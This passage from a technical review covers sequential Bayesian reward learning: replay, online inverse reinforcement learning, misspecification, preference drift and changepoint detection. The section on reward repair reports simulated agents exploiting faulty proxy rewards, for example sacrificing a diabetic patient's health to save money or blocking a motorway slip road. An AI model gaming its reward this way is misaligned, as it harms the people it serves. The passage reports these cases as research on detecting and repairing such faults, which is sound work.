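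A linear reward is less prone to this kind of forgetting. A robot learning from a lava map with no grass has no reason to change its grass weight, even if it has no record of how certain that weight was. A neural network scores both terrains using shared weights, so learning about lava can change the score for grass.

### What happened when the posterior was almost exact

Approximations such as variational continual learning can perform poorly. Kessler and colleagues tested this method on Split-MNIST, a benchmark that divides images of handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each. When all the tasks shared a single output layer, the method retained barely more than ordinary training did. The researchers asked whether a better approximation to the posterior would solve the problem.

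They tested this on five small tasks in which a network has to separate circles from squares on a plane. The network had a hidden layer of only ten units. After each task, they sampled the posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which draws from the true posterior if it runs for long enough. They ran 20 chains, discarded the first 1,000 steps of each and kept the next 10,000. They then fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the samples and used it as the prior for the next task.

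The network still forgot the earlier tasks, even though a network trained on all five at once classified every test point correctly, which shows that one set of weights can solve them all. Passing on the richer posterior brought no noticeable benefit over variational continual learning with one output layer, and a second set of toy tasks gave similar results. Variational continual learning with a separate output layer for each task did clearly better. Kessler and colleagues conclude that the separate layers, rather than the posterior passed from task to task, preserved the knowledge.

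The researchers blame the step in which they fitted the mixture. Networks drawn from the mixture were as accurate on the current task as those drawn from the original samples, so the mixture seemed to be a good summary. However, fitting it had removed probability from regions of the weights needed for the next task. They also tried normalizing flows, a more flexible way to describe a distribution, but these were unstable.

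A summary of beliefs about rewards may therefore still produce good behaviour in past environments but have lost the candidates that a future environment will require. The result is more relevant to rewards that are neural networks. Summaries of six linear weights won't necessarily fail in the same way, since the posterior over a network's weights has a far more complicated shape. Kessler and colleagues also found a different problem, which is that exact updating can forget when no single hypothesis fits all the tasks.

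### Storing some of the evidence

A robot can also keep old evidence and reuse it, which continual-learning researchers call replay. Kessler and colleagues compared several methods on Split-MNIST and a similar benchmark of clothing images. The models had to choose among all ten classes without being told which task an image came from. Methods with replay kept 200 examples per task, fewer than 2% of the digit images.

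| Method | Stored examples | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational continual learning | None | 33.0% | 32.8% |
| Variational continual learning | 200 per task | 53.0% | 61.1% |
| Separate output layers, chosen by the model's own uncertainty | None | 85.5% | 43.7% |
| Prototypical Bayesian Continual Learning | 200 per task | 93.7% | 82.7% |

Replay raised the average accuracy of variational continual learning, but the standard errors were 17 to 19 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Without stored examples, the method with separate output layers did well on digits but not on clothing.

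Kessler and colleagues proposed the method in the last row themselves. It uses an ordinary neural network to turn each image into a list of features, and applies Bayes' rule only to each class's average features and frequency. With so few quantities, the Bayesian updates have exact formulas. The stored examples stop the network from changing its features in ways that would make the old averages useless. One could build a reward learner the same way, with a network that measures features and a carefully computed posterior over a short list of reward weights.

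Stored evidence has other advantages for a reward learner. He and Dragan's agent needs its old proxies when a designer adds a feature. If an engineer discovers that β was too high, or that the agent counted one decision twice, they can correct the observation model and recompute the posterior from the stored evidence. An agent that kept only its final belief generally can't undo the mistake, because the belief doesn't record how much of its confidence came from each batch.

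The evidence often takes up little storage. For He and Dragan's car, a proxy is a list of six numbers, stored with a description of the traffic scene. Computation is the larger burden. If a robot recomputes its posterior from scratch after each of 100 batches, it evaluates 5,050 likelihoods for every candidate reward, compared with 100 if it carries its belief forward. Each likelihood may involve planning, although the robot can save some of the results. For a robot in someone's home, the stored evidence is also a record of what people did there, which they may not want it to keep.

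An agent could combine the two approaches by updating a compact belief after each batch and occasionally recomputing it from stored evidence. This would limit how far errors build up without a full recalculation after every batch.

### Reward learners that update as they go

Inverse reinforcement learning usually processes all the demonstrations together. Arora, Doshi and Banerjee (2018), in *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, address applications in which demonstrations keep arriving and there is no time to start over. Their incremental method extends maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning to partly hidden demonstrations. They prove that its performance improves steadily as demonstrations accumulate and that its error stays within a bound with a certain probability. They also report better performance and a speed-up in a simulation where a robot has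 to get past a continuous patrol that it can see only part of the time.

In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning with a linear reward and one fully visible environment, the likelihood depends on the demonstrations only through their number and their average feature counts. A robot can therefore update these two quantities exactly and discard the demonstrations. With several environments, it needs a separate average for each, because each has its own normalising constant. When part of a demonstration is hidden, the robot has to fill in the missing features using its current estimate of the reward, so its summary is no longer exact.

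Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, in *QuickLAP*, update a robot's reward from physical corrections and spoken comments. A driver might nudge the steering wheel and say "Stay away from the cones!" A language model identifies which features the comment is about, proposes a change to their weights and rates its own confidence. For each feature, the new weight is then

new weight = old weight + (σ² × Δφ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

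Δφ is how much the nudge changed the feature, and μ is the change in weight that the language model proposes. The variance σ² is low when the language model is confident, and the precision Λ is low for features that the comment mentions. Suppose Λ is 1, Δφ is 0.5 and μ is 2. If the language model is confident (σ² = 0.1), the weight rises by 1.86, close to the proposed 2. If it is not confident (σ² = 10), the weight rises by only 0.64, mostly because of the nudge.

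Abi Nader and colleagues' method carries forward the weights but not the precision, which it sets again for each correction according to what the person mentions. In a full Gaussian update, each comment would add 1/σ² to the precision. With Λ and σ² both equal to 1, the precision after ten comments would be 11, and the next comment would move the weight by a twelfth of the proposed change. Their robot moves it by half of the proposed change, however many comments came before. The robot therefore adapts quickly, much as it would with deliberate forgetting, but a single careless remark can undo a long series of consistent ones.

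In simulated driving past a cone and a puddle, the method's error in the learned weights was 0.076, compared with 0.594 for a robot that learned only from nudges. The error on a simulated robot arm fell from 0.102 to 0.044, a 56% reduction, although the paper's abstract reports over 70% for the arm and driving simulators. In a study with 15 non-expert drivers, the improvement was smaller but statistically significant, from 0.58 to 0.46. Drivers often gave comments such as "move to the right lane", which don't correspond to a single feature. They taught each version of the system in one traffic scenario, so the study didn't test how well the learned weights carry over to a new one.

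Bajgar and colleagues keep a fuller belief, in the form of a distribution over rewards. Their Q-based variational method trains a neural network to output a Gaussian distribution over Q*, the long-run value of each action, and then derives the reward distribution from it. Calculating a reward from Q* takes one step, while calculating Q* from a reward requires planning, so the method avoids solving a planning problem for every candidate reward. They applied it to grid worlds, a lunar lander, highway driving and two Atari games, and report that it is the first Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning method to train on raw pixels.

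Their Gaussian also represents how the values of different actions vary together, since demonstrations reveal only the differences in value between actions in the same state. Bajgar and colleagues criticise Chan and van der Schaar's (2021) earlier variational method because it learns a single estimate of Q* and therefore greatly understates the uncertainty about the reward.

The training objective of the Q-based method has the same two parts as that of variational continual learning, the fit to the demonstrations and the distance from a prior over rewards. Using the previous posterior as that prior would make the method sequential. The robot would have to carry forward the distribution over rewards rather than the one over Q*, because Q* changes with the environment.

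### One reward or a library of rewards

All these methods assume that every batch is evidence about the same reward. Other researchers expect rewards to differ between tasks or people, so they carry forward a library. In *Lifelong Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Mendez and colleagues build a library of components that all the tasks share, and represent each task's reward as a combination of them. A new task can reuse components learned from earlier tasks and help refine them.

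*Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2022) deals with people who do the same task in different ways. It builds on a method that divides each person's reward into a shared task reward and a strategy reward for their personal style. FLAIR, a related method from 2022, models a new person's behaviour as a mixture of strategies it has already learned if one fits well enough, and otherwise adds a new strategy.

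| Method | What it carries forward | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
| He and Dragan | 500 candidate lists of weights | Posterior over one reward |
| Bajgar and colleagues | A Gaussian over rewards, if used sequentially | Posterior over one reward |
| Arora and colleagues | A running estimate | One reward, no posterior |
| Abi Nader and colleagues | The latest weights, with their precision reset each time | One reward, no lasting posterior |
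| Mendez and colleagues | Shared components and a combination for each task | Library |
| *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* | A shared task reward and several strategy rewards | Library |
| FLAIR | A set of known strategies | Library |

A library of rewards avoids averaging the wishes of people who want different things, but it divides the evidence among the rewards. *Strategy Discovery and Mixture in Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* points out that rewards become more ambiguous when each one is learned from only part of the demonstrations. If the robot with the ramps kept a separate reward for each building, trips in the second building would no longer help it interpret those in the first. A shared task reward avoids some of this loss if the method correctly separates what everyone wants from what only one person wants.

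## Why can a correct update lead to wrong beliefs?

A robot that computes each posterior exactly can still become certain of something false. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the hypotheses the robot started with, so their probabilities sum to 1 even if all of them are wrong. Researchers call this misspecification, and it occurs when no candidate reward matches what people want or when the observation model doesn't match how people behave.

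Suppose people mind a robot crossing wet grass, which it churns into mud, but don't care about dry grass. The robot has one feature, "grass", for both. It considers two possible rewards, one that subtracts 1 point for each grass cell and one that subtracts nothing, and it assumes that β is 1. As on the earlier grass map, it can take three steps over dirt or two steps over two grass cells. It visits eight such maps after rain, and each time the designer's proxy keeps it on the dirt. That choice is 2.718 times as likely if grass carries a penalty, so each map adds 1 to the natural logarithm of the odds that grass is bad. After eight maps the log odds are 8, which is a probability of 0.9997.

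The ninth lawn is dry, and the designer's proxy sends the robot straight across. The robot's belief is wrong here, but its log odds fall only from 8 to 7 and its probability to 0.9991. It would need seven more dry lawns to return to even odds, and until then it takes the long way round each of them. The robot's arithmetic is correct, but neither of its candidates is right for both kinds of lawn, since one is wrong about dry lawns and the other about wet ones.

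### Settling on the closest false hypothesis

When every hypothesis is false, the posterior still has a predictable destination. It depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a true distribution p and a hypothesis q is

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) × ln [p(x) / q(x)]

where the sum runs over everything the robot might observe. On a wet lawn, a designer with β = 1 chooses dirt with probability 0.731. The hypothesis that grass is harmless gives this choice a probability of 0.269, so its divergence is 0.731 × ln(0.731/0.269) + 0.269 × ln(0.269/0.731), or 0.462. The hypothesis that grass is bad predicts the right probability and has a divergence of 0.

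Each batch changes the log odds between two hypotheses by the logarithm of their likelihood ratio. Over many batches from a fixed source, the average change approaches the difference between the hypotheses' divergences from that source. The odds in favour of the closer hypothesis therefore grow exponentially, however far it is from the truth. Berk proved in 1966 that the posterior concentrates on the hypotheses with the smallest divergence. In 2012, Kleijn and van der Vaart showed that under certain conditions the posterior approaches a narrow Gaussian around the closest hypothesis, but its width needn't reflect the real uncertainty.

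A robot that moves between environments doesn't have a fixed source. If 60% of its lawns are wet, the average divergence is 0.4 × 0.462, or 0.185, for the hypothesis that grass is bad and 0.277 for the hypothesis that grass is harmless. After 1,000 maps, the log odds would average about 92 in favour of grass being bad. If only 40% of the lawns are wet, they would average about 92 in favour of grass being harmless. Two robots built for the same people could therefore become certain of opposite conclusions about grass because one works in a rainier town.

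A finer set of hypotheses doesn't help. If the grass penalty can take any value, the robot settles on a compromise:

| Share of wet lawns | Closest penalty per grass cell | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 | Crosses every lawn, including wet ones |
| 40% | 0.41 | Crosses every lawn, including wet ones |
| 60% | 0.59 | Goes around every lawn, including dry ones |
| 90% | 0.89 | Goes around every lawn, including dry ones |

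If 60% of lawns were wet, the posterior would have a standard deviation of only about 0.03 after 1,000 maps. The robot would be confident that the penalty is 0.59, even though no kind of lawn has that penalty. If it then moved somewhere drier, its estimate would become wrong in a new way.

### Features the robot doesn't have

In the earlier examples, the robot had a weight for lava, and its posterior over that weight stayed wide until it encountered lava, so it could at least be cautious. It has no weight for the wetness of the lawn and therefore no uncertainty about it, so worst-case planning can't protect the robot from a possibility that none of its hypotheses includes.

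One of the test problems in Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, has the same fault on a larger scale. An agent sets lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, using a proxy reward that omits the political damage lockdowns cause. The agent keeps strict rules in place even when few people are infected.

### A wrong rationality parameter

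A wrong β is often harmless in a single environment. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if people follow the Boltzmann model, an agent with unlimited evidence and the wrong β still learns a reward that ranks every policy correctly. Only the scale of the weights is wrong, and this doesn't change the agent's decisions.

This works only if the reward's scale can change. Suppose the robot knows that each step costs 1 point, and the designer avoids the grass shortcut 73.1% of the time because each grass cell costs 1 extra point. A robot that assumes β = 5 would infer a grass penalty of 0.6, and one that assumes β = 0.2 would infer a penalty of 3. When the robot has little evidence, assuming too high a β also makes it overconfident.

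People may also be more reliable in some environments than in others. Suppose the true penalty is 1 point for each cell of grass or mud. On a map she knows well, a designer with β = 2 avoids the grass 88% of the time. On an unfamiliar map her β is 0.5, and she avoids the mud 62% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 1 on both maps infers a penalty of 2 for grass and 0.5 for mud. It will then drive through three cells of mud to avoid one of grass, losing 3 points instead of 1.

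### Mistakes that repeat

In the Boltzmann model, mistakes are random, so they tend to average out. In ten choices between options 1 point apart, a person with β = 1 makes two or three mistakes, and the good choices outweigh them. But if she makes the same mistake all ten times, she misleads the robot as badly as if it had counted one mistake ten times. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, note that people err systematically, through biases, forgetfulness and limited planning, and that repeated errors mislead an agent that expects random noise.

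Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, tested inference in randomly generated environments and in a driving environment. Inference was much worse when the agent assumed the Boltzmann model but the person was irrational in a different way. In many cases, an agent that knew the type of irrationality but had its strength wrong did much better than one that assumed the Boltzmann model. For a short-sighted driver, even a model with the wrong form of short-sightedness did better than the Boltzmann model.

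### What the person believes about the environment

Some mistakes arise because the person rating a robot misunderstands how it works. In *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, Gong and Zhang (2020) describe a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood, so it sensibly stays out of the living room. Its owner doesn't know about the problem and gives it a low rating. If the robot assumes that she knows what it can do, it wrongly concludes that its route was bad.

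The error can reverse the inferred reward. In one of Gong and Zhang's simulations, a robot moves around a 49-cell grid with a good location in one corner and a bad one in another, and the simulated person thinks "up" moves the robot down and "down" moves it up. If she wants the robot at the bottom, she will approve when it chooses "up". A robot that assumes she understands the controls will conclude that she wants it at the top.

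Gong and Zhang's method jointly infers the reward and the person's beliefs about the robot. It assumes that the person uses those beliefs to work out what the robot should do, then rates the robot's behaviour by how closely it matches. Gong and Zhang report that the method recovered people's true preferences in simulation and in a user study where the robot's appearance misled participants, while methods that ignored the false beliefs could learn the opposite of what people wanted.

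### How accurate does the human model have to be?

No observation model will be exactly right. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, remark that a complete account of how preferences produce behaviour would answer many of the main questions in cognitive science and psychology. The practical question is whether a slightly wrong model leads to a slightly wrong reward or a very wrong one.

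Skalse and Abate (2022) study which errors an agent can tolerate when it has unlimited data from one environment. They judge the learned reward by whether it has the same best policies as the intended one or by whether it ranks all policies in the same order, which is harder to achieve.

| What the agent assumes about people | Errors that keep the best policies right | Errors that keep the whole ranking right |
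|---|---|---|
| They always act optimally | None | None |
| They follow the Boltzmann model | Any, if people sometimes take every action and take the best ones most often | A wrong β only |
| They maximise reward plus a bonus for random behaviour (maximum causal entropy) | No simple description | A wrong weight on the bonus only |

The Boltzmann model's tolerance in the middle column applies only to the environment the evidence came from. Suppose a person avoids one cell of grass 90% of the time and one cell of lava 90% of the time, although lava is five times as bad. A Boltzmann agent correctly learns to avoid both, but it wrongly infers that they are equally bad, at 2.2 points each if β is 1. It therefore chooses the lava on a new map where it has to cross either two cells of grass or one of lava.

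None of the three models tolerates an error in the environment's dynamics or in the discount factor, the number by which people are assumed to multiply a reward's value for each step they wait. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the rewards rank all policies alike. They find that an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the dynamics can put the learned reward 0.5 away from the intended one. In 2022, they had presumed that a small error of this kind would do little harm.

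A correct update can lead to wrong beliefs because the free numbers c(s), from the discussion of several environments, let the agent give states arbitrarily large values. If the agent gives a state a value of 1,000 and uses a discount factor of 0.90 when the correct one is 0.91, its reward for entering that state is off by 10 points. Unless something limits the values, this error can outweigh every real preference.

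The 2024 paper also proves that no model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward is robust to small errors in the observed behaviour. Two opposite rewards can both leave a person almost indifferent. If a grass cell is worth −0.01 points, someone with β = 1 avoids it 50.25% of the time, and if it is worth +0.01 points, they avoid it 49.75% of the time. A tiny error in the model is therefore enough to make the agent infer the opposite reward.

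### A more hopeful result

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, study an agent that picks the single reward that best fits the evidence. They show that if actions are continuous, then for any set of demonstrations one can construct a human who behaves almost exactly as the agent assumes, but whose reward the agent gets badly wrong. This human departs from the agent's assumptions only at the exact actions in the data, and Hong and colleagues think such a case is unlikely in practice.

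Their positive result limits the error under further assumptions:

expected squared error in the reward's parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The divergence measures how much the person's actual behaviour differs from the agent's model of it, averaged over the states the person visits. Halving this divergence halves the limit. The constant c comes from a condition called strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if increasing a reward parameter makes an action less likely, increasing it further can't make that action more likely again. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that violates this condition.

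They also give upper bounds on the divergence for particular biases, such as short-sightedness, but these bounds can be very loose. With four actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the bound is 7.3, whereas a model that predicted actions at random would have a divergence of at most 1.39. The experiments therefore support the claim that small biases do little harm better than the formulas do.

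In those experiments, simulated people underestimated how often their moves on a grid would go wrong, were short-sighted, or misjudged the thrusters in a spacecraft-landing game. The reward error stayed small when the divergence was small. Hong and colleagues also collected landings from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these players, and gradually moved the agent's model of the players from near-optimal play towards that policy. As the model improved, the agent estimated the landing pad's location more accurately.

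Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and do not show whether log-concavity is common. They also criticise measuring error by the distance between reward parameters, because a tiny reward function and its negative are close together but lead to opposite behaviour.

The two results are compatible. Skalse and Abate allow almost any reward function and look for the worst case, while in each of Hong and colleagues' experiments the agent knew everything except one number. A robot with six well-chosen features is closer to those experiments, and Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the candidate rewards may remove some of their worst cases. However, the restriction helps only if the intended reward is still among the candidates, which it isn't with wet grass.

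### Can behaviour separate goals from mistakes?

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that no amount of observed behaviour would let an agent learn both the observation model and the reward. They describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, which turns any reward into a policy and contains all of the person's skill and biases. The agent sees only the resulting policy, p(R). For any policy and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that policy, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward.

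Several environments can resolve the ambiguity between rewards only when the agent already knows how people plan. Staff who send the robot up the left ramp may be competent and want it at the loading bay, or they may always choose the worst option and want it kept away from the bay. The second building doesn't help the robot distinguish these cases, because staff who always choose the worst option would again act exactly like competent staff with the opposite goal.

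The obvious response is to prefer simple explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails too. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Some very simple explanations are absurd:

- The person wants nothing and acts this way regardless.
- The person's only goal is to take exactly the actions she takes.
- The person's only goal is to avoid those actions, and she fails every time.

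Some explanations of human behaviour take barely more code than a description of the behaviour itself. A sensible explanation, with real goals and human biases, also contains information about which actions were mistakes, so it is probably longer. Negating both the planner and the reward in an explanation gives another of nearly the same length with the opposite goals. If the two minus signs add 5 bits, a simplicity prior favours the original by only 32 to 1, and no observation will change those odds.

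Critics reply that a sensible explanation of behaviour may be complex but no more complex than the behaviour itself. People do have goals and make plans, so the shortest program that reproduces their behaviour might work by representing both. Critics also say that the same argument would count against using simplicity in science, where it is still useful, because one could add cancelling minus signs to any theory. Defenders answer that a scientist needs a theory to predict observations, and a theory with cancelling signs predicts the same ones. But an agent that serves people needs to know their goals, and if it gets the sign wrong, it will pursue the opposite of what they want.

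The dispute over simplicity is unsettled, but either way an agent needs some assumption about how people's choices relate to their goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption because the agent can't infer it from behaviour. The Boltzmann model is one, and so is Gong and Zhang's assumption that people would plan well if their beliefs were true. People make similar assumptions when they judge each other's mistakes, and they often agree, which suggests that an agent could use the same ones.

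### Letting poorly explained evidence count for less

Bobu and colleagues proposed in 2018 that a robot should estimate β from each correction instead of fixing it in advance. If no candidate reward explains a correction well, the robot infers a low β and changes its beliefs about the reward only slightly. They reported that this reduced unintended learning when people physically corrected a robot arm, and in 2020 they extended the approach to demonstrations.

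Suppose the robot can cross a lawn in two steps over grass, go around it in three steps over dirt, or take a six-step detour. A person sends it on the detour because a dog is asleep on the three-step path, and the robot has no feature for dogs. With β fixed at 1, the robot's probability that grass is bad rises from 0.5 to 0.727, the same as if she had chosen the three-step path. Suppose instead that the robot initially gives equal probability to β being 1 or 0.1. The detour is a poor choice whether or not grass is bad, so the probability that β is 1 falls to 0.08, and the probability that grass is bad rises only to 0.535. That probability would have risen to 0.637 if she had chosen the three-step path.

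This protection also makes the robot learn more slowly from good evidence. The method can't detect a missing feature while a wrong hypothesis explains the evidence well. For example, if a person carefully walks around eight wet lawns, their behavior fits the hypothesis that they reliably avoid grass because they dislike it. The robot would then raise its estimate of β and become even more confident that the person dislikes grass.

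### Noticing that something is missing

A predictive check can reveal the problem once the weather changes. Before each update, the robot calculates how probable the new evidence was under its current beliefs. After eight wet lawns, it expects the designer to cross a lawn with probability 0.269, so one crossing is not surprising. Three crossings in a row have a probability of about 0.02, which should prompt someone to investigate. At β = 5, the robot would have given the first crossing a probability of only 0.007. A low β makes the robot allow for more human error, but it also makes the robot slower to detect errors in its own beliefs.

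The check can't identify the cause, because the same evidence can appear if the designer was careless, the robot lacks a feature, or people have changed their minds about grass.

Another precaution is to temper the likelihoods, which means raising each one to a power between 0 and 1. With a power of 0.25, each wet lawn adds 0.25 to the log odds, so after eight lawns the probability that grass is bad is 0.88 instead of 0.9997. This is a more reasonable level of confidence in a dubious model. But dry lawns also count for less, so the robot still needs eight of them to get back to even odds. In the long run, it still settles on the same false hypothesis.

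Adding the missing feature solves the problem. Suppose an engineer adds wetness to the robot's list of features, and the robot has kept its old evidence and a record of the weather. It now considers three equally likely possibilities: all grass is bad, only wet grass is bad, or no grass is bad. The eight wet lawns support the first two equally, so each has a probability of 0.5. After one dry lawn, the probability that only wet grass is bad rises to 0.731. The same observation hardly changed the robot's beliefs when it had only one feature.

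### Repairing a proxy only where it fails

Engineers may not know which feature to add. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore leave the proxy in place and learn a correction to it, a method they call Preference-Based Reward Repair:

repaired reward = proxy reward + correction

The correction is a neural network that scores each step using the state, the action and the next state. The agent trains a policy on the current reward, and people compare the policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as a simple rule or an earlier system. The agent then fits the correction to these comparisons, trains a new policy, and repeats.

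Many corrections could explain the same answers, so the method favours small ones. Where the proxy ranked two trajectories correctly, the method keeps the correction close to zero on both. Where the proxy ranked them wrongly, the method does this only for the better trajectory, so the worse one loses reward. This suits proxies that give too much reward to some kinds of bad behaviour. The method relaxes both preferences over time in case the proxy has other faults. If people objected to the robot crossing a wet lawn, the correction could lower the reward for crossing wet lawns without changing it for dry ones, provided the robot's sensors register wetness.

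Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the method on the pandemic problem and three others:

| Task | Fault in the proxy | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Giving insulin to a patient with diabetes | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
| Driving a group of cars on a motorway | Rewards average speed | Blocks the slip road so that other cars can't join |
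| Watering tomatoes on a grid | Counts tomatoes that only look watered | Goes to a sprinkler that makes them look watered |

The repaired rewards produced better policies than the reference policy on all four tasks. Within the number of comparisons tested, the method matched or beat every alternative, including learning a reward from comparisons alone. Its advantage was statistically significant at some stage on every task except the motorway. However, the researchers ran each experiment with only three random seeds and simulated the human answers from the intended reward with Boltzmann noise. The results therefore show that the method can repair a faulty proxy, but not that it can cope with systematic human errors.

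On the insulin task, training for longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, so some faults remained for the agent to exploit. The method also produces a single corrected reward with no measure of uncertainty. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues consider it an advantage that nobody has to specify a prior, but an agent that uses the reward in a new environment can't tell which parts of the correction are supported by evidence. They repaired each reward in the environment where it had failed and didn't test whether the corrections would work in another environment.

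## What happens when people's preferences change?

When people change their minds, a correct belief about what they want can become wrong. Suppose a park's managers want the robot to keep off the grass. The robot works on ten maps there, with the same two routes as on the earlier lawns, and each time the designer's proxy keeps it on the dirt. At β = 1, each of these choices again adds 1 to the log odds that grass is bad, so after ten maps the log odds are 10, a probability of 0.99995.

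The managers then decide that they no longer care about tidy grass. The designer's proxies now send the robot across the lawn, and each one subtracts 1 from the log odds. The robot needs ten of them to get back to even odds. After a hundred maps of keeping off the grass, it would need a hundred. Such a belief is stale, meaning that it is confident and fitted the past evidence but no longer fits what people want. The arithmetic is the same as for the robot that couldn't tell wet grass from dry, but this robot's candidates are adequate, since each was correct at some point.

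The update rule causes the delay because it assumes that the intended reward is the same for every batch, so it gives a choice from three years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. If the intended reward changes over time, which researchers call preference drift, the robot needs a rule that allows for it.

### Giving old evidence less weight

The simplest change is to weaken the old belief a little before each update. A forgetting factor λ, between 0 and 1, does this:

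Pₖ(w) ∝ P(Dₖ | w, Mₖ) × Pₖ₋₁(w)^λ × P₀(w)^(1−λ)

The power λ flattens the old belief, and the last factor pulls it back towards the original prior. With two candidates that start at even odds, the rule becomes

new log odds = λ × old log odds + evidence from the new batch

With λ = 0.8, a batch counts in full when it arrives, for 0.8 of its value after the next batch, for 0.64 after the one following, and so on. If every batch adds 1, the log odds cannot exceed 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5, which corresponds to a probability of 0.993. After the ten maps in the park, the log odds are 4.46. Three contrary choices then take them to 2.57, 1.06 and −0.15, so the third reverses the belief. A robot with a much longer record starts closer to 5 and needs a fourth contrary choice to reverse its belief.

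The tempering described earlier doesn't have this effect, because it weakens old and new evidence equally. With a forgetting factor, a belief at its ceiling reverses once the old evidence has lost half its weight, which takes 4 batches at λ = 0.8 and 14 at λ = 0.95.

But a robot with a short memory is easily misled by chance. A designer with β = 1 who still minds the grass sends the robot across it 26.9% of the time. At λ = 0.8, a few such mistakes close together are enough to reverse the robot's belief. In the long run, it would assign the wrong preference a probability above 50% about 7% of the time, even if the designer's preference never changed. A robot that never forgets would almost never be wrong after a hundred maps. Raising λ makes the robot steadier but slower to follow a real change, so the engineer has to guess how quickly people's preferences change.

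Forgetting also makes the order of the batches matter. Ten choices against grass followed by three in favour leave the log odds at −0.15, but the log odds end at 4.20 if the three in favour come first. The robot may visit ten maps in a day or in a year, so it makes more sense to discount evidence by its age than by the number of batches that came after it.

### A reward that can switch

Instead of weakening the evidence, the robot can include the possibility of change in its model. Suppose there is a 5% chance before each batch that people switch from minding grass to not minding it, or the other way round. If p is the robot's probability that grass is bad, it first makes a prediction,

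predicted p = 0.95 × p + 0.05 × (1 − p)

and then applies Bayes' rule to the new batch as usual.

If the designer keeps avoiding grass, p settles at 0.97, because the robot always leaves room for a recent switch. One contrary choice brings it down to 0.82, a second to 0.57 and a third to 0.32. Here is how the three rules compare after the ten maps in the park:

| Rule | After ten choices against grass | One contrary choice | Two | Three |
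|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reward | 0.99995 | 0.9999 | 0.9997 | 0.9991 |
| Forgetting factor of 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.46 |
| 5% chance of a switch | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.32 |

Forgetting and switching lead to similar behaviour in this example. An advantage of the switching model is that its 5% describes people, so an engineer could check it against records of how often the managers have changed their instructions. But the engineer also has to specify what people might switch to, which is obvious with two candidates but not with a trillion.

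### Weights that wander

Preferences may also shift gradually. A common model for this is a random walk, in which the intended weight moves by a small random step between batches:

weight now = weight before + random step with mean 0 and variance q

The Gaussian update from the discussion of storing beliefs needs only one change. Before each new report, the robot adds q to its variance, because the weight may have moved since the last one:

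1 / new variance = 1 / (old variance + q) + 1 / error variance

This is a simple Kalman filter. Suppose the engineers' reports of a penalty have an error variance of 1, and q is 0.1. The robot's variance settles at 0.27 instead of shrinking towards zero, and each report moves the estimate 27% of the way to the reported value. If the penalty drops from 2 to 0, three typical reports bring the estimate down to 0.78. A robot that assumed a fixed penalty and had already received a hundred reports would need about a hundred more to bring its estimate down to 1.

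Once the variance has settled, each report counts for 73% as much as the one after it. The filter therefore amounts to a forgetting factor of 0.73, which the robot calculates from assumptions about how fast preferences drift and how noisy the reports are.

Choices that follow the Boltzmann model aren't Gaussian reports, so the filter is only approximate for them. The robot can add q to the variances and then fit a new Gaussian with the Laplace approximation. A particle filter can instead make a small random change to every candidate reward before each update. These changes model the drift in the reward, whereas for a fixed reward they only made the belief less precise.

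### Working out when the change happened

A forgetting factor discards old evidence whether or not preferences have changed. It would be better to keep everything since the last change and discard the earlier evidence, but the robot doesn't know when the change happened. *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) handles this by giving a probability to every possible run length, the time since the last change.

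When a new batch arrives, each run length has two possible futures. The run can continue, or a change can end it and reset the length to zero. If h is the chance of a change at each step, then

P(run grows to r + 1) ∝ P(run r) × P(new batch | last r batches) × (1 − h)

P(run resets to 0) ∝ h × sum over all r of P(run r) × P(new batch | last r batches)

In both formulas, P(new batch | last r batches) is the probability the robot would give the new batch using only the evidence since the last change. Run lengths that predict the new batch well become more probable relative to those that don't. To predict what comes next, the robot averages its predictions over all the run lengths.

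Suppose the robot in the park is practically certain that grass is bad, the probability of a change, h, is 5%, and the robot would start again from even odds after a change. The designer then sends it across the grass. The probability of this choice is 0.269 if nothing has changed and 0.5 if something has. If the robot considers only whether a change came just before the first crossing or not at all, its probability of a change rises from 5% to 9%. Second, third and fourth crossings raise it to 18%, 36% and 59%. With a more reliable designer (β = 5), the first crossing alone would raise it to 80%. How soon a robot can detect a change depends heavily on how consistent people were before it.

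Adams and MacKay demonstrated the method on 4,050 measurements taken while drilling a well, on three years of stock-market returns in the 1970s, and on the dates of British coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962. In the drilling data, the run length dropped to zero where the average jumped. The list of run lengths grows with every observation, but discarding the least likely ones keeps the average computation proportional to the expected run length.

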